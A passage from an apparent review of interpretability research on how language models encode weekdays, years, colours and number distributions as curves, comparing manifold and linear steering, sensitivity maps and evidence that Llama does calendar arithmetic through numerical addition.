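Bhalla and colleagues used a route of this kind at layer 19 of the same model but did not compare it with a spline. They divided each concept's range into 5 to 10 bins, found each bin's centroid in principal-component space and moved in straight steps from one to the next. For temperature, they tracked the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" as the model completed a sentence that gave a temperature in degrees. The probabilities changed smoothly in the expected order. Temperature is a helpful case because the model answers in words even though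 the curve comes from prompts containing numbers.

### Measuring how natural an output is

To put a number on the difference, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the steered outputs strayed from the output curve. For a steered output p and the nearest point q on that curve, the distance is

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when the two are identical. Adding this up over the 50 points of a route gives what they call its energy. For weekdays the average energy was 0.34 for manifold steering and 0.93 for linear steering. Per point, that is about 0.007 against 0.019, or a typical overlap with the curve of 99.3% against 98.1%. Both routes therefore stay close to the curve on average, although an average can hide a few bad points in the middle.

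Steered outputs are scored against a fitted curve. For weekdays, the model's real outputs fix the curve at only seven points, and the spline fills in the gaps between them. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday scores badly even if the model sometimes gives that answer when it is unsure between the two. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the measure as a tractable stand-in for how likely an output is. Measuring the distance to the nearest output the model has produced without steering would avoid the problem.

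Layer 28 is also close to the output, and Gupta and colleagues found that steering around the weekday ring at layer 2 changes the output in steps rather than smoothly.

### Working backwards from the outputs

The reverse test starts from the outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues picked 20 points along the output curve between two days and searched for a path of activations that would make the model produce them. The search began from the straight line and could adjust ten control points in the first 32 principal components. For weekdays, the search objective did not reward staying near the activation curve.

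The path it found nevertheless bent towards that curve. Measured by the distance from each point to the nearest point on the curve, the optimised weekday paths had an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. The other three tasks gave similar contrasts on all the measures:

| Task | Distance correlation: curved, straight | Energy: curved, straight | R² in the reverse test: optimised, straight |
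|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 0.89, 0.53 | 0.36, 1.09 | 0.75, 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999, 0.71 | 2.42, 6.95 | 0.78, 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999, 0.36 | 5.21, 13.49 | 0.47, 0.24 |

This is better evidence than the forward test because the search could have found another route. It is still limited, because the target outputs include near-certain "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", so a successful path has to reach activations that produce those answers, and the centroids are an obvious place to find them. The R² also ignores movement in directions that the curved path doesn't use. For months, letters and ages, the researchers added a small penalty to keep the search away from unusually long activations. Such activations can evidently produce similar outputs, so the outputs alone don't determine a unique path.

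The forward comparison was also flawed, because linear steering replaced the whole activation, while manifold steering replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest. Some of the damage from linear steering could therefore come from erasing other information. This can't explain the results for weekdays or letters. Activations from the 49 weekday prompts vary in at most 48 dimensions, and those from the 48 letter prompts in at most 47, so the 64 components contain everything that differs between prompts. Linear steering had 2.7 times the energy of manifold steering for weekdays and 2.9 times for letters, similar to the ratios for months (3.0) and ages (2.6), where the flaw could matter.

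### Steering two coordinates separately

With a surface, unlike a curve, we can test whether one coordinate can change while the other stays fixed. Wurgaft and colleagues used a task in which the model learns the surface from its prompt. They assigned ordinary words, such as "film" and "rain", to the 25 positions of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model 2,048 words from a random walk on the grid. After enough steps, the model predicts words that are next to the current one on the grid, even though their ordinary meanings are unrelated.

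The 25 centroids formed a bowl-like sheet, and the researchers fitted a smooth surface to it with row and column as coordinates. Changing the row coordinate moved the model's predictions up or down the grid and left the column almost unchanged, and changing the column coordinate did the reverse. With linear steering, the predictions jumped between the endpoints. Distances along the fitted activation surface correlated at 0.99 with distances along the fitted output surface, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances.

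Increasing one feature that is active near "film" could make the model behave as though it were nearer to "film", but it wouldn't control row and column separately. The evidence for separate control comes from plots averaged over five prompts, and the researchers supplied the true grid positions when they fitted the surface. A 9 × 9 cylinder, with one coordinate that wraps round and one that doesn't, gave similar results.

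Weekdays also have a second coordinate, which tracks how certain the model is. In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, Wurgaft and colleagues grouped questions by the number of days to add: 1 to 5, 6 to 10, 11 to 15 and 16 to 20. Larger additions made the model less certain. Each group formed its own ring, and the rings stacked into a rough cylinder. Steering around any of the first three rings kept the days in order, and the answers were less certain on the rings for larger additions.

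They also tried a small video model that predicts the next frame as a car climbs out of a valley. When they steered in a straight line between two positions, the frames predicted at the halfway point showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car. When they steered along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. These frames are more informative than the correlation of 0.99 between activation and output distances. In this experiment, the researchers calculated the output probabilities from the activation's distance to points on the activation curve, which guaranteed some agreement.

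### Changing release years in Llama 2

Modell steered with the curves that the Manifold Probe had fitted to the release years of songs, films and books. The test used 1,400 works that had played no part in the fitting, 200 from each decade. Modell changed the activation at the last token of the work's title and recorded the probability of every year from 1945 to 2025 as the model completed a sentence about the release date. The intervention was

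x_new = x + αφ(z)

where φ(z) is the fitted curve's point for the target year z, and α = 100. Modell repeated it for 70 target years at each of the 32 layers, which makes 2,240 interventions per work. The score was the probability that the model named a year within two years of the target.

Steering worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade the work came out. Its effect dropped sharply after layer 15, and from layer 20 onwards it did no better than no steering. By then the model has probably moved the information to later tokens, as with the weekdays in the replacement experiments. Success also varied a lot with the target year. Steering towards the 1950s often stopped the model from naming a year at all, while other targets hardly affected its ability to complete the sentence. Modell claims only some success in moving the answers to the target.

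This differs from what Wurgaft and colleagues call manifold steering. Modell's formula adds the new year without removing the old one. By the probe's definition, φ(z) already has the size at which activations encode the year, so multiplying it by 100 moves the activation far outside the fitted curve. At that strength, the old year has little effect, and the target depends mostly on the direction of φ(z).

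The direction can identify a year only because the curve bends. On a straight timeline, the vectors for 1995 and 2015 would point the same way and differ only in length. Steering to particular years is therefore some evidence that the model uses more than a single "earlier or later" axis. But Modell reports no straight-line baseline, so the experiment doesn't show how much steering along the curve improves on ordinary steering.

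### Changing beliefs about a list of numbers

Nobody knows what the model should output halfway between two weekdays. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studied a case where the right answer is known. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve with a certain mean and standard deviation. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly match the bell curve. A mean of 500, halfway between 300 and 700, is as valid as either, so the researchers could record the activations it produces.

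With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lie along a curve. Sarfati and colleagues took last-layer activations for a mean of 300 and steered them towards 700, aiming to change only the mean. When they steered in a straight line, the outputs had become much too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. When they steered along a spline through the centroids, the mean moved while the standard deviation stayed near 100.

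The extra spread probably comes from ways in which the model's outputs differ from bell curves, perhaps in the probabilities of numbers far from the mean. If the outputs were perfect bell curves, the straight route would work. Apart from a final rescaling, the logits are a linear function of the last-layer activation, so halfway along a straight route each logit is roughly the average of its values at the two ends. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, and the average of two equally wide parabolas centred on 300 and 700 is an equally wide parabola centred on 500. The rescaling would, if anything, make the resulting bell curve too narrow.

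Another of their experiments complicates the idea that the model naturally follows the curve. When the numbers in the list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly, but its outputs spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The unsteered model thus leaves the curve that represents a standard deviation of 100, which is reasonable when the evidence conflicts. A wide output between 300 and 700 is a failure if the aim is to change only the mean, but the model might still produce such an output without steering.

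Sarfati and colleagues also steered with linear probes, training one for each mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Pushing along the difference between the probe directions for 700 and 300 distorted the outputs, much as the straight route had. Moving smoothly from one probe direction to the next kept the standard deviation steady, but only between means of about 300 and 500. The best direction for reading a value may not be the one that stores it, so even a well-ordered family of probes is an imperfect guide for steering.

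### Setting a group of SAE features jointly

All these experiments moved activations along curves fitted to centroids or labelled data, and none set the strengths of SAE features. In the circle with eight features, the equivalent way to go from 0° to 90° would be to fade out the 0° feature while raising the 45° feature, then fade out the 45° feature while raising the 90° feature. Halfway through each step, both features would have a strength of 0.541. Raising only the 90° feature leaves the 0° feature fully on, which gives the radius of 1.41 in the first example.

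No published experiment appears to have moved a concept along a curve in this way. Researchers have set groups of SAE features together, but for concepts without a known order. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used an SAE at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and linked features in adjacent layers when their strengths rose and fell together across a prompt. They found groups for countries and for relations such as "capital city". They then set the China group to zero and raised the Nigeria group to make the model answer a question about China as though it were about Nigeria.

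Changing the country this way worked in 96% of cases, changing the relation in 93%, and changing both in 90%. With only the most influential feature for each concept, the figures were 83%, 83% and 75%. The groups did better, but the single features also did well. A group can span many layers, while a single feature acts at one, so some of the advantage may come from intervening in more places. Countries have no natural order, so this experiment doesn't test movement along a shape.

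Steering with a group of features can also work better than steering with one simply because the push is larger. Raising five perpendicular features by 1 each moves an activation 2.24 times as far as raising one of them by 1.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) is slightly more relevant to the geometry. It reports that steering improves when features with similar representations are added to the selected ones. We would expect this if the features tile a manifold, but also if they are merely redundant.

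Block-sparse featurizers would make the missing experiment easier. In an example from Jerpelea and Ananthram, a whole colour circle switches on as one block, so a researcher could change the hue by rotating the block's coordinates instead of coordinating dozens of separate features. With either tool, a convincing test would compare the handover with steering a single feature by the same total amount, and with raising the same features in a scrambled order.

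## Whether the positions between known values mean anything

Steering from Monday to Thursday along a fitted curve takes the activation through Tuesday and Wednesday, but also through long stretches that correspond to no day and are there only because researchers drew a line through seven points. These stretches might be real states of the model, such as late Monday evening or uncertainty between Monday and Tuesday. They might also be regions that no ordinary text produces and the model does not use. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested the weekday circle to find out and concluded that the days behave like seven separate states, although earlier evidence had supported a continuous week.

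### Early Monday and late Monday

In Engels and colleagues' plots, the days sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. Their definition of a multi-dimensional feature allows such gaps, but they thought that filling them would make the circle more convincing as a representation of time. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer-30 activations onto the weekday plane. "Very early" moved each day towards the day before it, and "very late" moved it towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects.

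We would expect this result if the model represents the week as continuous. But the evidence is a plot, with no comparison to phrases unrelated to time and no test of whether the model uses the shift.

The second piece of evidence comes from steering. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations along their weekday curve at layer 28, the model's probabilities shifted smoothly from each day to the next. Goodfire, whose researchers worked on that experiment, more cautiously describes the model's outputs as seven clusters in a rough circle, to which the researchers fitted a path.

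In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested positions between the weekdays. They fitted a closed weekday curve, drew random points along it and blended each point into a model's activations while the model answered unrelated requests. A second language model graded the answers on whether they mentioned a day naturally, read fluently and followed the request, and on how many different days came up. On a combined scale from 0 to 2, the curve scored 1.93 in Gemma-3-27B, 1.73 in Qwen-3.5-4B and 1.71 in Llama 3.1 8B.

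So the model still functions when given points in the gaps. But a model that treats a point a third of the way from Monday to Tuesday as Monday would also get the top score, because its answer mentions Monday. Random points from a flat subspace around the weekdays' average also scored up to 1.81 in Llama, slightly better than the curve. Fitting the curve without some of the days, which leaves it wider gaps to cross, lowered its score by only 0.02 to 0.09 in these three models. The scores don't show whether the answers mentioned the withheld days.

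### Steering early instead of late

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve in Llama 3.1 8B, but at layer 2. They steered the model at the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and measured the effect at the full stop. They avoided weekday arithmetic for their main test because it practically forces the model to name a day, which could make any representation look discrete. The seven day names account for 74% of the next-token probability at the answer position in an arithmetic question, compared with 2% after their sentences.

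The intervention was

x = a + σ(u) − c

where a is the original activation, c is the centroid of the day in the sentence and σ(u) is the curve's point at position u. Everything else about the sentence stays in place. As u moved round the ring in equal steps, the output hardly changed near each day and then changed quickly in the gap before the next, like a staircase with seven steps. Steering at layer 28 produced a much smoother rise.

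They found the same contrast with the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. With those questions, though, the early and late tests differ in more than the layer, because the early one changes the day in the question and the late one changes the answer. A cleaner comparison keeps the steering at layer 2 and measures the effect at each layer from 3 to 31. The contrast between days and gaps grows with depth, so it doesn't come only from the model's final choice of word.

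Steering may become step-like even if each layer contributes very little. Suppose every layer responds 2.5% less than average to a small step at a day's position and 2.5% more to the same step midway between two days. Over the 26 layers from 2 to 28, the ratio between the two responses grows to (1.025/0.975)²⁶, or about 3.7. Over three layers, it grows to only about 1.2. Steering can therefore be step-like near the input and smooth near the output of the same model.

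This weakens most of the support that late steering seemed to give to continuity, because little computation remains after layer 28 that could sharpen the differences. But the staircase doesn't rule out a continuous representation, since a model could hold a continuous quantity at layer 2 and round it later, which would still make the output move in steps.

### Measuring sensitivity

To look at the gaps more directly, Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly later layers react to tiny changes at each position. Let x be the steered activation at layer 2 and y the resulting activation at layer 28. The Jacobian J is the table of rates at which each entry of y changes with each entry of x. Its Frobenius norm combines them into one number:

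‖J‖ = √(Σ Jᵢⱼ²)

The norm weights all directions equally. For a tiny step in a random direction, the average squared change in y is the squared length of the step times ‖J‖²/4,096, where 4,096 is the number of entries in x.

They estimated the norm at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre, out to 1.6 times the ring's radius. The resulting map has seven minima, one at each day. The low regions also stretch inwards and outwards from the ring, which gives *Spokes, not a Ring* its title. The next table shows how many times more sensitive the model is between days than at them, for points on the ring itself:

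| Direction of the tiny step | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, perpendicular to the space the days span | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together (the norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The first row shows the staircase in another form. The last row tests more directly whether positions in the gaps are unusual for the model. The effect is modest in Llama and absent in GPT-2 XL. The seven minima are clear on a map, but in Llama the gaps are only 12% more sensitive than the days. On the arithmetic questions, the figure was 22%.

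One possible explanation for the seven peaks is that the model's vocabulary contains seven day names, whose logits change a lot as the activation moves around the ring. Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output and measured again. The overall signal shrank substantially but the seven peaks remained, so the day names amplify the pattern but don't fully explain it. Random sets of 14 other tokens showed the same pattern. The tokens whose logits followed the sevenfold pattern most closely weren't weekday words, and their output directions were no closer to those of the weekday names than a random token's.

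The objection about the choice of curve is harder to dismiss. A spline passes through the seven centroids, but it may not follow the model's route between them, if there is one. High sensitivity in the gaps might only mean that the spline has missed that route. The map of distances helps a little, because a path that cuts the corners or bulges outwards within the mapped surface still has to cross the sensitive regions. But the map can't rule out a path that leaves the surface. Gupta and colleagues concede the point, and reply that a fitted curve that misses the model's states would itself be a problem for anyone using it to interpret or steer the model.

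### What a plateau is evidence of

Treating low sensitivity as a sign of a real state relies on earlier work on activation plateaus, which are regions where an activation can change somewhat without changing the output much. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually moved activations just after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's. The output stayed nearly constant, then changed abruptly at a boundary. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training. Prompts with different meanings tended to fall in different regions.

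If the activations that text produces sit on plateaus, a sensitive position may be one that text doesn't produce. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives this inference some support, reporting that artificial activations assembled from SAE features lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. But their results in a different sensitivity test hadn't predicted this, so sensitivity tests can give conflicting results about how realistic the same vectors are.

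Nobody has established why plateaus exist. One proposal is that they come from error correction. A network that computes with many features in superposition has to suppress the interference between them, so it should damp small disturbances and let genuine features through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models by pushing early activations along directions for concepts such as gender and wealth, and along mixtures of two such directions. They fitted the responses with an exponent p, which would be 2 if only the size of the push mattered, and found about 2.3 for the concept directions. At that value, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push about 5% larger than either direction alone to leave the plateau. Random directions and principal components gave values near 2.

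The pattern recurred in all six models, but the effect is small, and it shows which directions a model is sensitive to, not which positions occur in real text. Gupta and colleagues say that the cause of plateaus is unsettled and that it is unclear whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. Their other three tests don't depend on this one.

### Time of day

If the week ran continuously round the ring, each day would occupy about 51°, and midnight would lie about 26° from the middle of a day. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock times. Early hours shifted each day towards the previous one and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had seen in Mistral. But the largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty" produced shifts of similar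 size.

The model does represent the time of day at the weekday token, but 99.8% of the variation among the averages for different hours lies outside the weekday plane, and the main clock-time direction makes an angle of 88° with that plane. Day and hour therefore look like two separate coordinates, as in a diary with a column for each day, where 11 p.m. on Monday isn't next to 1 a.m. on Tuesday.

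They then tested whether the small shift within the plane affects the model's output. They steered the weekday token in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured the average hour the model predicted. A point halfway to Thursday should mean 12 hours later. Moving the token along the ring, up to that point, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size off the ring, along the direction that separates "late" from "early", made the prediction 1.1 hours later, and the opposite push made it 1.8 hours earlier. A random push of that size had almost no effect.

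This is the strongest of their tests. The continuous hypothesis predicts a large effect of a known size, and the off-ring push shows that the experiment could have detected a much smaller one. The test rules out time of day as the meaning of the arcs, at least in Llama and in these sentences, but does not address other meanings they might have.

### Uncertainty between two days

A position between Monday and Tuesday might instead mean that the model is unsure which day applies. That would fit the way probability shifts smoothly under late steering. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", covering all 21 pairs of days, both orders and five degrees of preference. They recorded the layer-28 activation at the full stop.

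As the preference between the two days became more even, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke rather than round the ring to the other. When the sentence favoured the second day, between 76% and 95% of activations lay along that day's spoke. At an even split, the average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the day was certain.

Averaging the two days' activations would give a point midway between them in angle, like the midpoint of a straight steering route, with a radius that shrinks more the further apart the days are. The actual activations instead tended to stay near one day's angle and weaken. That fits the cone-like picture, in which the angle gives the day and the radius gives the strength.

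Gupta and colleagues needed to look at individual activations because the mean can fall between Monday and Wednesday even when half the activations lie near each day and none lie in between. For days two or three apart, they could separate two clusters in all six families of wording, including percentages and odds. For neighbouring days the clusters merged, which is a problem because the disputed arcs are the ones between neighbouring days.

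The activations were also spread widely around the spokes. They lay about 0.2 days from the nearest spoke, whether or not the sentence expressed certainty, compared with an average of 0.25 days for a random angle. So the test shows that uncertainty lowers the radius without noticeably changing the angle, but it is weaker evidence that the angles between spokes are empty.

### Weekdays in ordinary text

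Activations for some other concept that nobody has thought to test might lie on the arcs between days. Gupta and colleagues looked for such a concept in their web excerpts. The arcs look well populated there at first, because activations for the same day scatter widely.

The probing results showed that most of that scatter comes from context that shifts all seven days together. Context moves the ring but barely rotates it, and subtracting the shared shift leaves seven clusters with a scatter of 0.23 ring radii.

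If the remaining scatter is equal in all directions, the part along the circle corresponds to about 9°, while the midpoint between two neighboring days is about 26° from each. A few activations would still reach the midpoint, but no more than ordinary variation around seven separate points would produce.

The design leaves out phrases like "Monday night", a common way of expressing an in-between time. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activation at "Monday" can't reflect the word that follows. The effect would also be hard to find at "night", because the ring shrinks to roughly a tenth of its size at the tokens after the weekday. Within that limit, the natural-text result agrees with the time-of-day result, and neither relies on plateaus.

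No reply to *Spokes, not a Ring* seems to have appeared yet.

### How seven separate words can form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show how word statistics can lead a model to arrange discrete states in a circle. In ordinary text, how often two months appear together depends on how far apart they are in the year, not on which two they are. The researchers prove that this symmetry produces the circular geometry in word-embedding models.

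If every entry in a table of co-occurrences for the seven days depends only on the gap between the two days, each row is the row above shifted along by one, and the table's principal components are always waves. When neighbouring days appear together most often and the frequency falls steadily with distance, the leading pair is cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7), where k numbers the days. These are the coordinates of the weekday circle. The calculation uses only whole-number values of k, so it includes no points between days, such as half past eleven on Monday night.

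The calendar order can be real and show which days are similar, even though the arcs between days carry no information. Gupta and colleagues make this point, and they don't regard the circular arrangement as spurious.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) makes the related argument that, as inputs, words form a finite, separated set with no meaningful path from one token to the next, while images can change smoothly because light does. Weekday activations at layer 2 are close to the input and come from seven single-token names, so they favour discreteness about as much as any example could.

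*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) takes the opposite view and reports that models assign meaning to blends of token embeddings even when the blend matches no well-defined concept. The two views are partly compatible. A model may respond in an orderly way to a blend that no text would ever produce. Its response would then be continuous, but the blend still wouldn't be one of the model's ordinary states.

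### Concepts with real values in between

Weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work. The character count in a line of text and the mean of a list of numbers are better candidates for a filled curve, because ordinary inputs produce many intermediate values.

Colour has received the most attention. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on images of shapes in 100 evenly spaced hues. The average activations formed a closed curve, and real inputs fell all along it. But the spacing was uneven, with hues that English speakers call green bunched together, so the curve reflected colour categories even though it was continuous.

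The positions also predicted behaviour. When the models chose which of several coloured squares looked most like a target, their confidence correlated at 0.78 to 0.84 with how much closer the chosen colour was to the target than the alternatives were, measured by similarity between activations. The correlation was only 0.60 to 0.66 when closeness was measured on the colour wheel. This is better evidence for meaningful intermediate positions than any available for weekdays, but it is correlational. The steering experiments in the same study switched between six named colours without passing through the hues in between. The activations also came from the output of the vision encoder, close to an input that is itself continuous.

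Bhalla and colleagues steered between colour centroids at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B while the model named colours from their hex codes (six-character codes for shades on a screen). The names changed smoothly and predictably. Hex codes include millions of real intermediate values, so the path between centroids probably stays closer to natural activations than an arc between weekdays does. But a smooth change when steering at a middle layer doesn't show whether the names would change in steps when steering at layer 2. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares the arrangement of colours in text models with human colour perception. This tests whether the distances match, but not whether the model uses the points between colours.

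Modell fitted the curve for calendar years to the release dates of songs, films and books, expressed as decimals, so the data included values within each year as well as across years. The steering test targeted whole years and allowed an error of two years, so it couldn't show whether the model distinguishes March from October of the same year. Bassi and Tomar found no coherent curve to test for the size of numbers.

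A model may not represent something continuously even if it varies continuously. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a model that reconstructs three-dimensional objects. Across 53,000 objects, the features behaved approximately like discrete states with abrupt transitions, even though an object's shape can vary smoothly.

Nobody appears to have run the full set of weekday tests on a concept of this kind. Hue would suit them because researchers can produce an image for any angle and compare its activation with the fitted curve. If low sensitivity marks the positions that real inputs occupy, sensitivity should be low all the way round the hue circle. If sensitivity instead has a few minima at red, green, blue and the other named colours, plateaus reflect the model's categories, and the minima at the seven weekdays would be weaker evidence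 about whether the arcs between them are empty.

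## Whether the model computes with the shape

When researchers overwrite Monday's point on the weekday circle with Thursday's, the model's answer to "Two days from Monday is" changes from Wednesday to Saturday. This shows only that some later part of the model reads the day from the circle's plane. That part might turn the point two days further round the circle, or it might convert Thursday to a number, add two and convert the total back to a day. Both procedures give Saturday, so the replacement can't distinguish them and isn't enough to establish Engels and colleagues' conclusion that the circle is a basic unit of the calculation.

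### Adding by rotation

The rotation hypothesis comes from small transformers trained only on modular addition, where totals wrap round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that the networks that generalised well had arranged the numbers in circles. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues described how a one-layer transformer adds with such circles, a method that Zhong and colleagues later named the Clock algorithm. It places the two numbers at angles α and β and finds the total's position from

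cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

In the weekday example, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and a shift of three days is at (−0.90, 0.43). The formulas give (−0.90, −0.43), which is Friday.

Zhong and colleagues also found networks that used the same kind of circle in a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza algorithm. These networks average the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average of Tuesday and "three days" lies at 103°, half of Friday's 206°, and later steps double the angle. So knowing that a network uses a circle for addition isn't enough to tell which algorithm it runs.

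### A cycle with a beginning and an end

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues tested the rotation hypothesis on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with shifts of up to two full cycles, and gave it plain sums such as "6+8=".

The model's mistakes were the first evidence to suggest it wasn't using rotation. If it were rotating around a circle, "four months after January" and "four months after November" should be equally easy, because a circle has no first month. Llama answered every months question correctly when the month's number plus the shift was 12 or less, but only 55% when the total was higher. For weekdays the figures were 95% and 65%. Higher totals also tend to involve longer shifts, which are probably rarer in training text, so the pattern doesn't rule out rotation. Llama also did poorly on explicit questions such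 as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?", even with numbers as small as those in the months task.

### Finding where the inputs combine

To find where the addition happens, the researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), the method from the GPT-2 patching dispute, to look for the directions that carry a given variable, such as the month in the question. Each trial uses two prompts. Take "two months after April" as the original and "six months after October" as the source. The researcher copies part of the source's activation into the original, and the expected answer depends on what that part holds:

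| What the copied part holds | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| The source's month (October) | December |
| The source's shift (six) | October |
| The source's finished answer (April) | April |

The copied part is a subspace with k dimensions. If R is a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length one, and h_o and h_s are the original and source activations, the new activation is

h_new = h_o + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_o)

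Training adjusts R so that the model gives the expected answer as often as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The success rate on held-out pairs of prompts is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Feucht and colleagues ran a separate search for each task, variable and layer at the final token. They allowed up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition. In every task the change came at layer 18, in the MLP block:

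| Task | Input value, just before the block | Shift, just before the block | Answer, just after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The accuracy for the input month fell by about 80 points after the block ran. A result had replaced the separate inputs. In plain addition, the two numbers were never cleanly separable, perhaps because the model had already mixed them.

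These accuracies warrant some caution because DAS trains its directions on the model's answers. The held-out pairs also reuse prompts, because Llama answers only about 70 of the 98 weekday questions correctly. Those 70 prompts allow about 4,800 ordered pairs, of which the researchers drew 4,096. Four separate searches agree on the location, which is more convincing than any one accuracy figure.

The researchers then looked for the circle with the same kind of five-component circular probe that Engels and colleagues used. At the weekday's or month's own token, they found it throughout the layers. At the final token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although they could already patch the answer after layer 18. A five-component probe can miss a circle that lies in directions with little variance, so its failure at layer 18 doesn't rule out a circle there.

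### Patching between tasks

The model could answer a months question by rotating around a twelve-month circle or by adding ordinary numbers. These hypotheses predict different effects from putting an activation from that question into a different task. On the circle, totals of 2 and 14 are the same point, February, so if the model rotates, that point doesn't record which total it came from. If the model adds, a question about six months after August should produce an activation that records the total 14, since August is month 8.

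Feucht and colleagues copied the answer from questions about months into plain addition prompts at layer 18. Patching from "Six months after August" made the model output 14 (8 + 6). Across all patches, the model gave the expected total, or that total plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers. The patch never raised the probability of a month's name, although this is weaker evidence because the model is already much more likely to output a number after an addition prompt.

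The reverse patch worked too. Copying from "6+8=" into a months question made the model answer February. For all three cyclic tasks, the model converted the patched total into the right month, day or hour at least 40% of the time, and for months it did about as well as on ordinary questions. The copied subspace was the union of the two tasks' answer subspaces. DAS had learned each subspace within its own task, so neither was trained to transfer to the other task.

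The patches also suggested that when Llama gets a months question wrong, it has often added correctly and then failed to convert the total to a month. For example, it gets "twenty months after October" wrong, where the correct total is 30. When the researchers patched from months questions that Llama had answered incorrectly, the correct total appeared 63% of the time.

The extra 100, which turns 14 into 114, may appear because questions about months never need a hundreds digit, so the patch leaves that digit unset. Weekday totals, more strangely, come out four too high. With Monday as 1, a total of 6 produces 10. For patches in the other direction, the researchers therefore treated 5 as Monday, a numbering they chose after seeing the results and don't claim to understand. A single constant can't create a consistent pattern across many totals, so the weekday result still supports numerical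 addition, though less neatly than the results for months or hours.

### Circles of two, five and ten

The total itself turned out to have a circular representation, though not one with a period of seven or twelve. A Fourier feature of period T represents a number n by the pair cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), a position on a circle that closes every T steps. Earlier work had found such features for numbers, with periods that suit the decimal system. The angles show how these circles differ from a circle of months:

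| Total | Month | Period 12 | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | February | 60° | 0° | 144° | 72° | 36° |
| 4 | April | 120° | 0° | 288° | 144° | 72° |
| 14 | February | 60° | 0° | 288° | 144° | 252° |

The numbers 2 and 14 fall at the same point on a circle of period 12. Circles of period 2, 5 and 10 together separate 2 from 14, but separating 4 from 14 takes a period longer than 10.

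Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these periods only on plain addition. Applied to months, weekdays and hours at layer 18, the same probes showed circles of period 2, 5 and 10. The researchers then used the probes to steer the model. For example, to change a question's total to 6, they set the angle on each circle to the angle for 6, and on average the model's answer shifted to June. Because the probes were trained without any months, this transfer is strong evidence that the tasks share a representation.

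However, to steer the model, the researchers had to multiply each circle's radius by ten, which puts the activation far outside its normal range. Results also varied between prompts. Steering "Seven months after January" worked for most targets, but steering "Three months after January" largely failed. The researchers suggest that these features alone may not fully override what later layers compute. The weekday numbering was also awkward here, because steering worked best with Saturday as 0. The shift of four turns Saturday's 6 into 10, which ends in 0, so the two numberings agree if only the last digit matters.

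### Twenty-eight neurons

The MLP block at layer 18 has roughly 14,000 neurons, each of which adds a fixed direction to the residual stream when it is active. Feucht and colleagues selected the 28 whose directions lay most nearly within the answer subspace for addition. They then set either these 28 or all the others in the block to zero:

| Task | Normal accuracy | The other neurons at zero | The 28 at zero | Chance |
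|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
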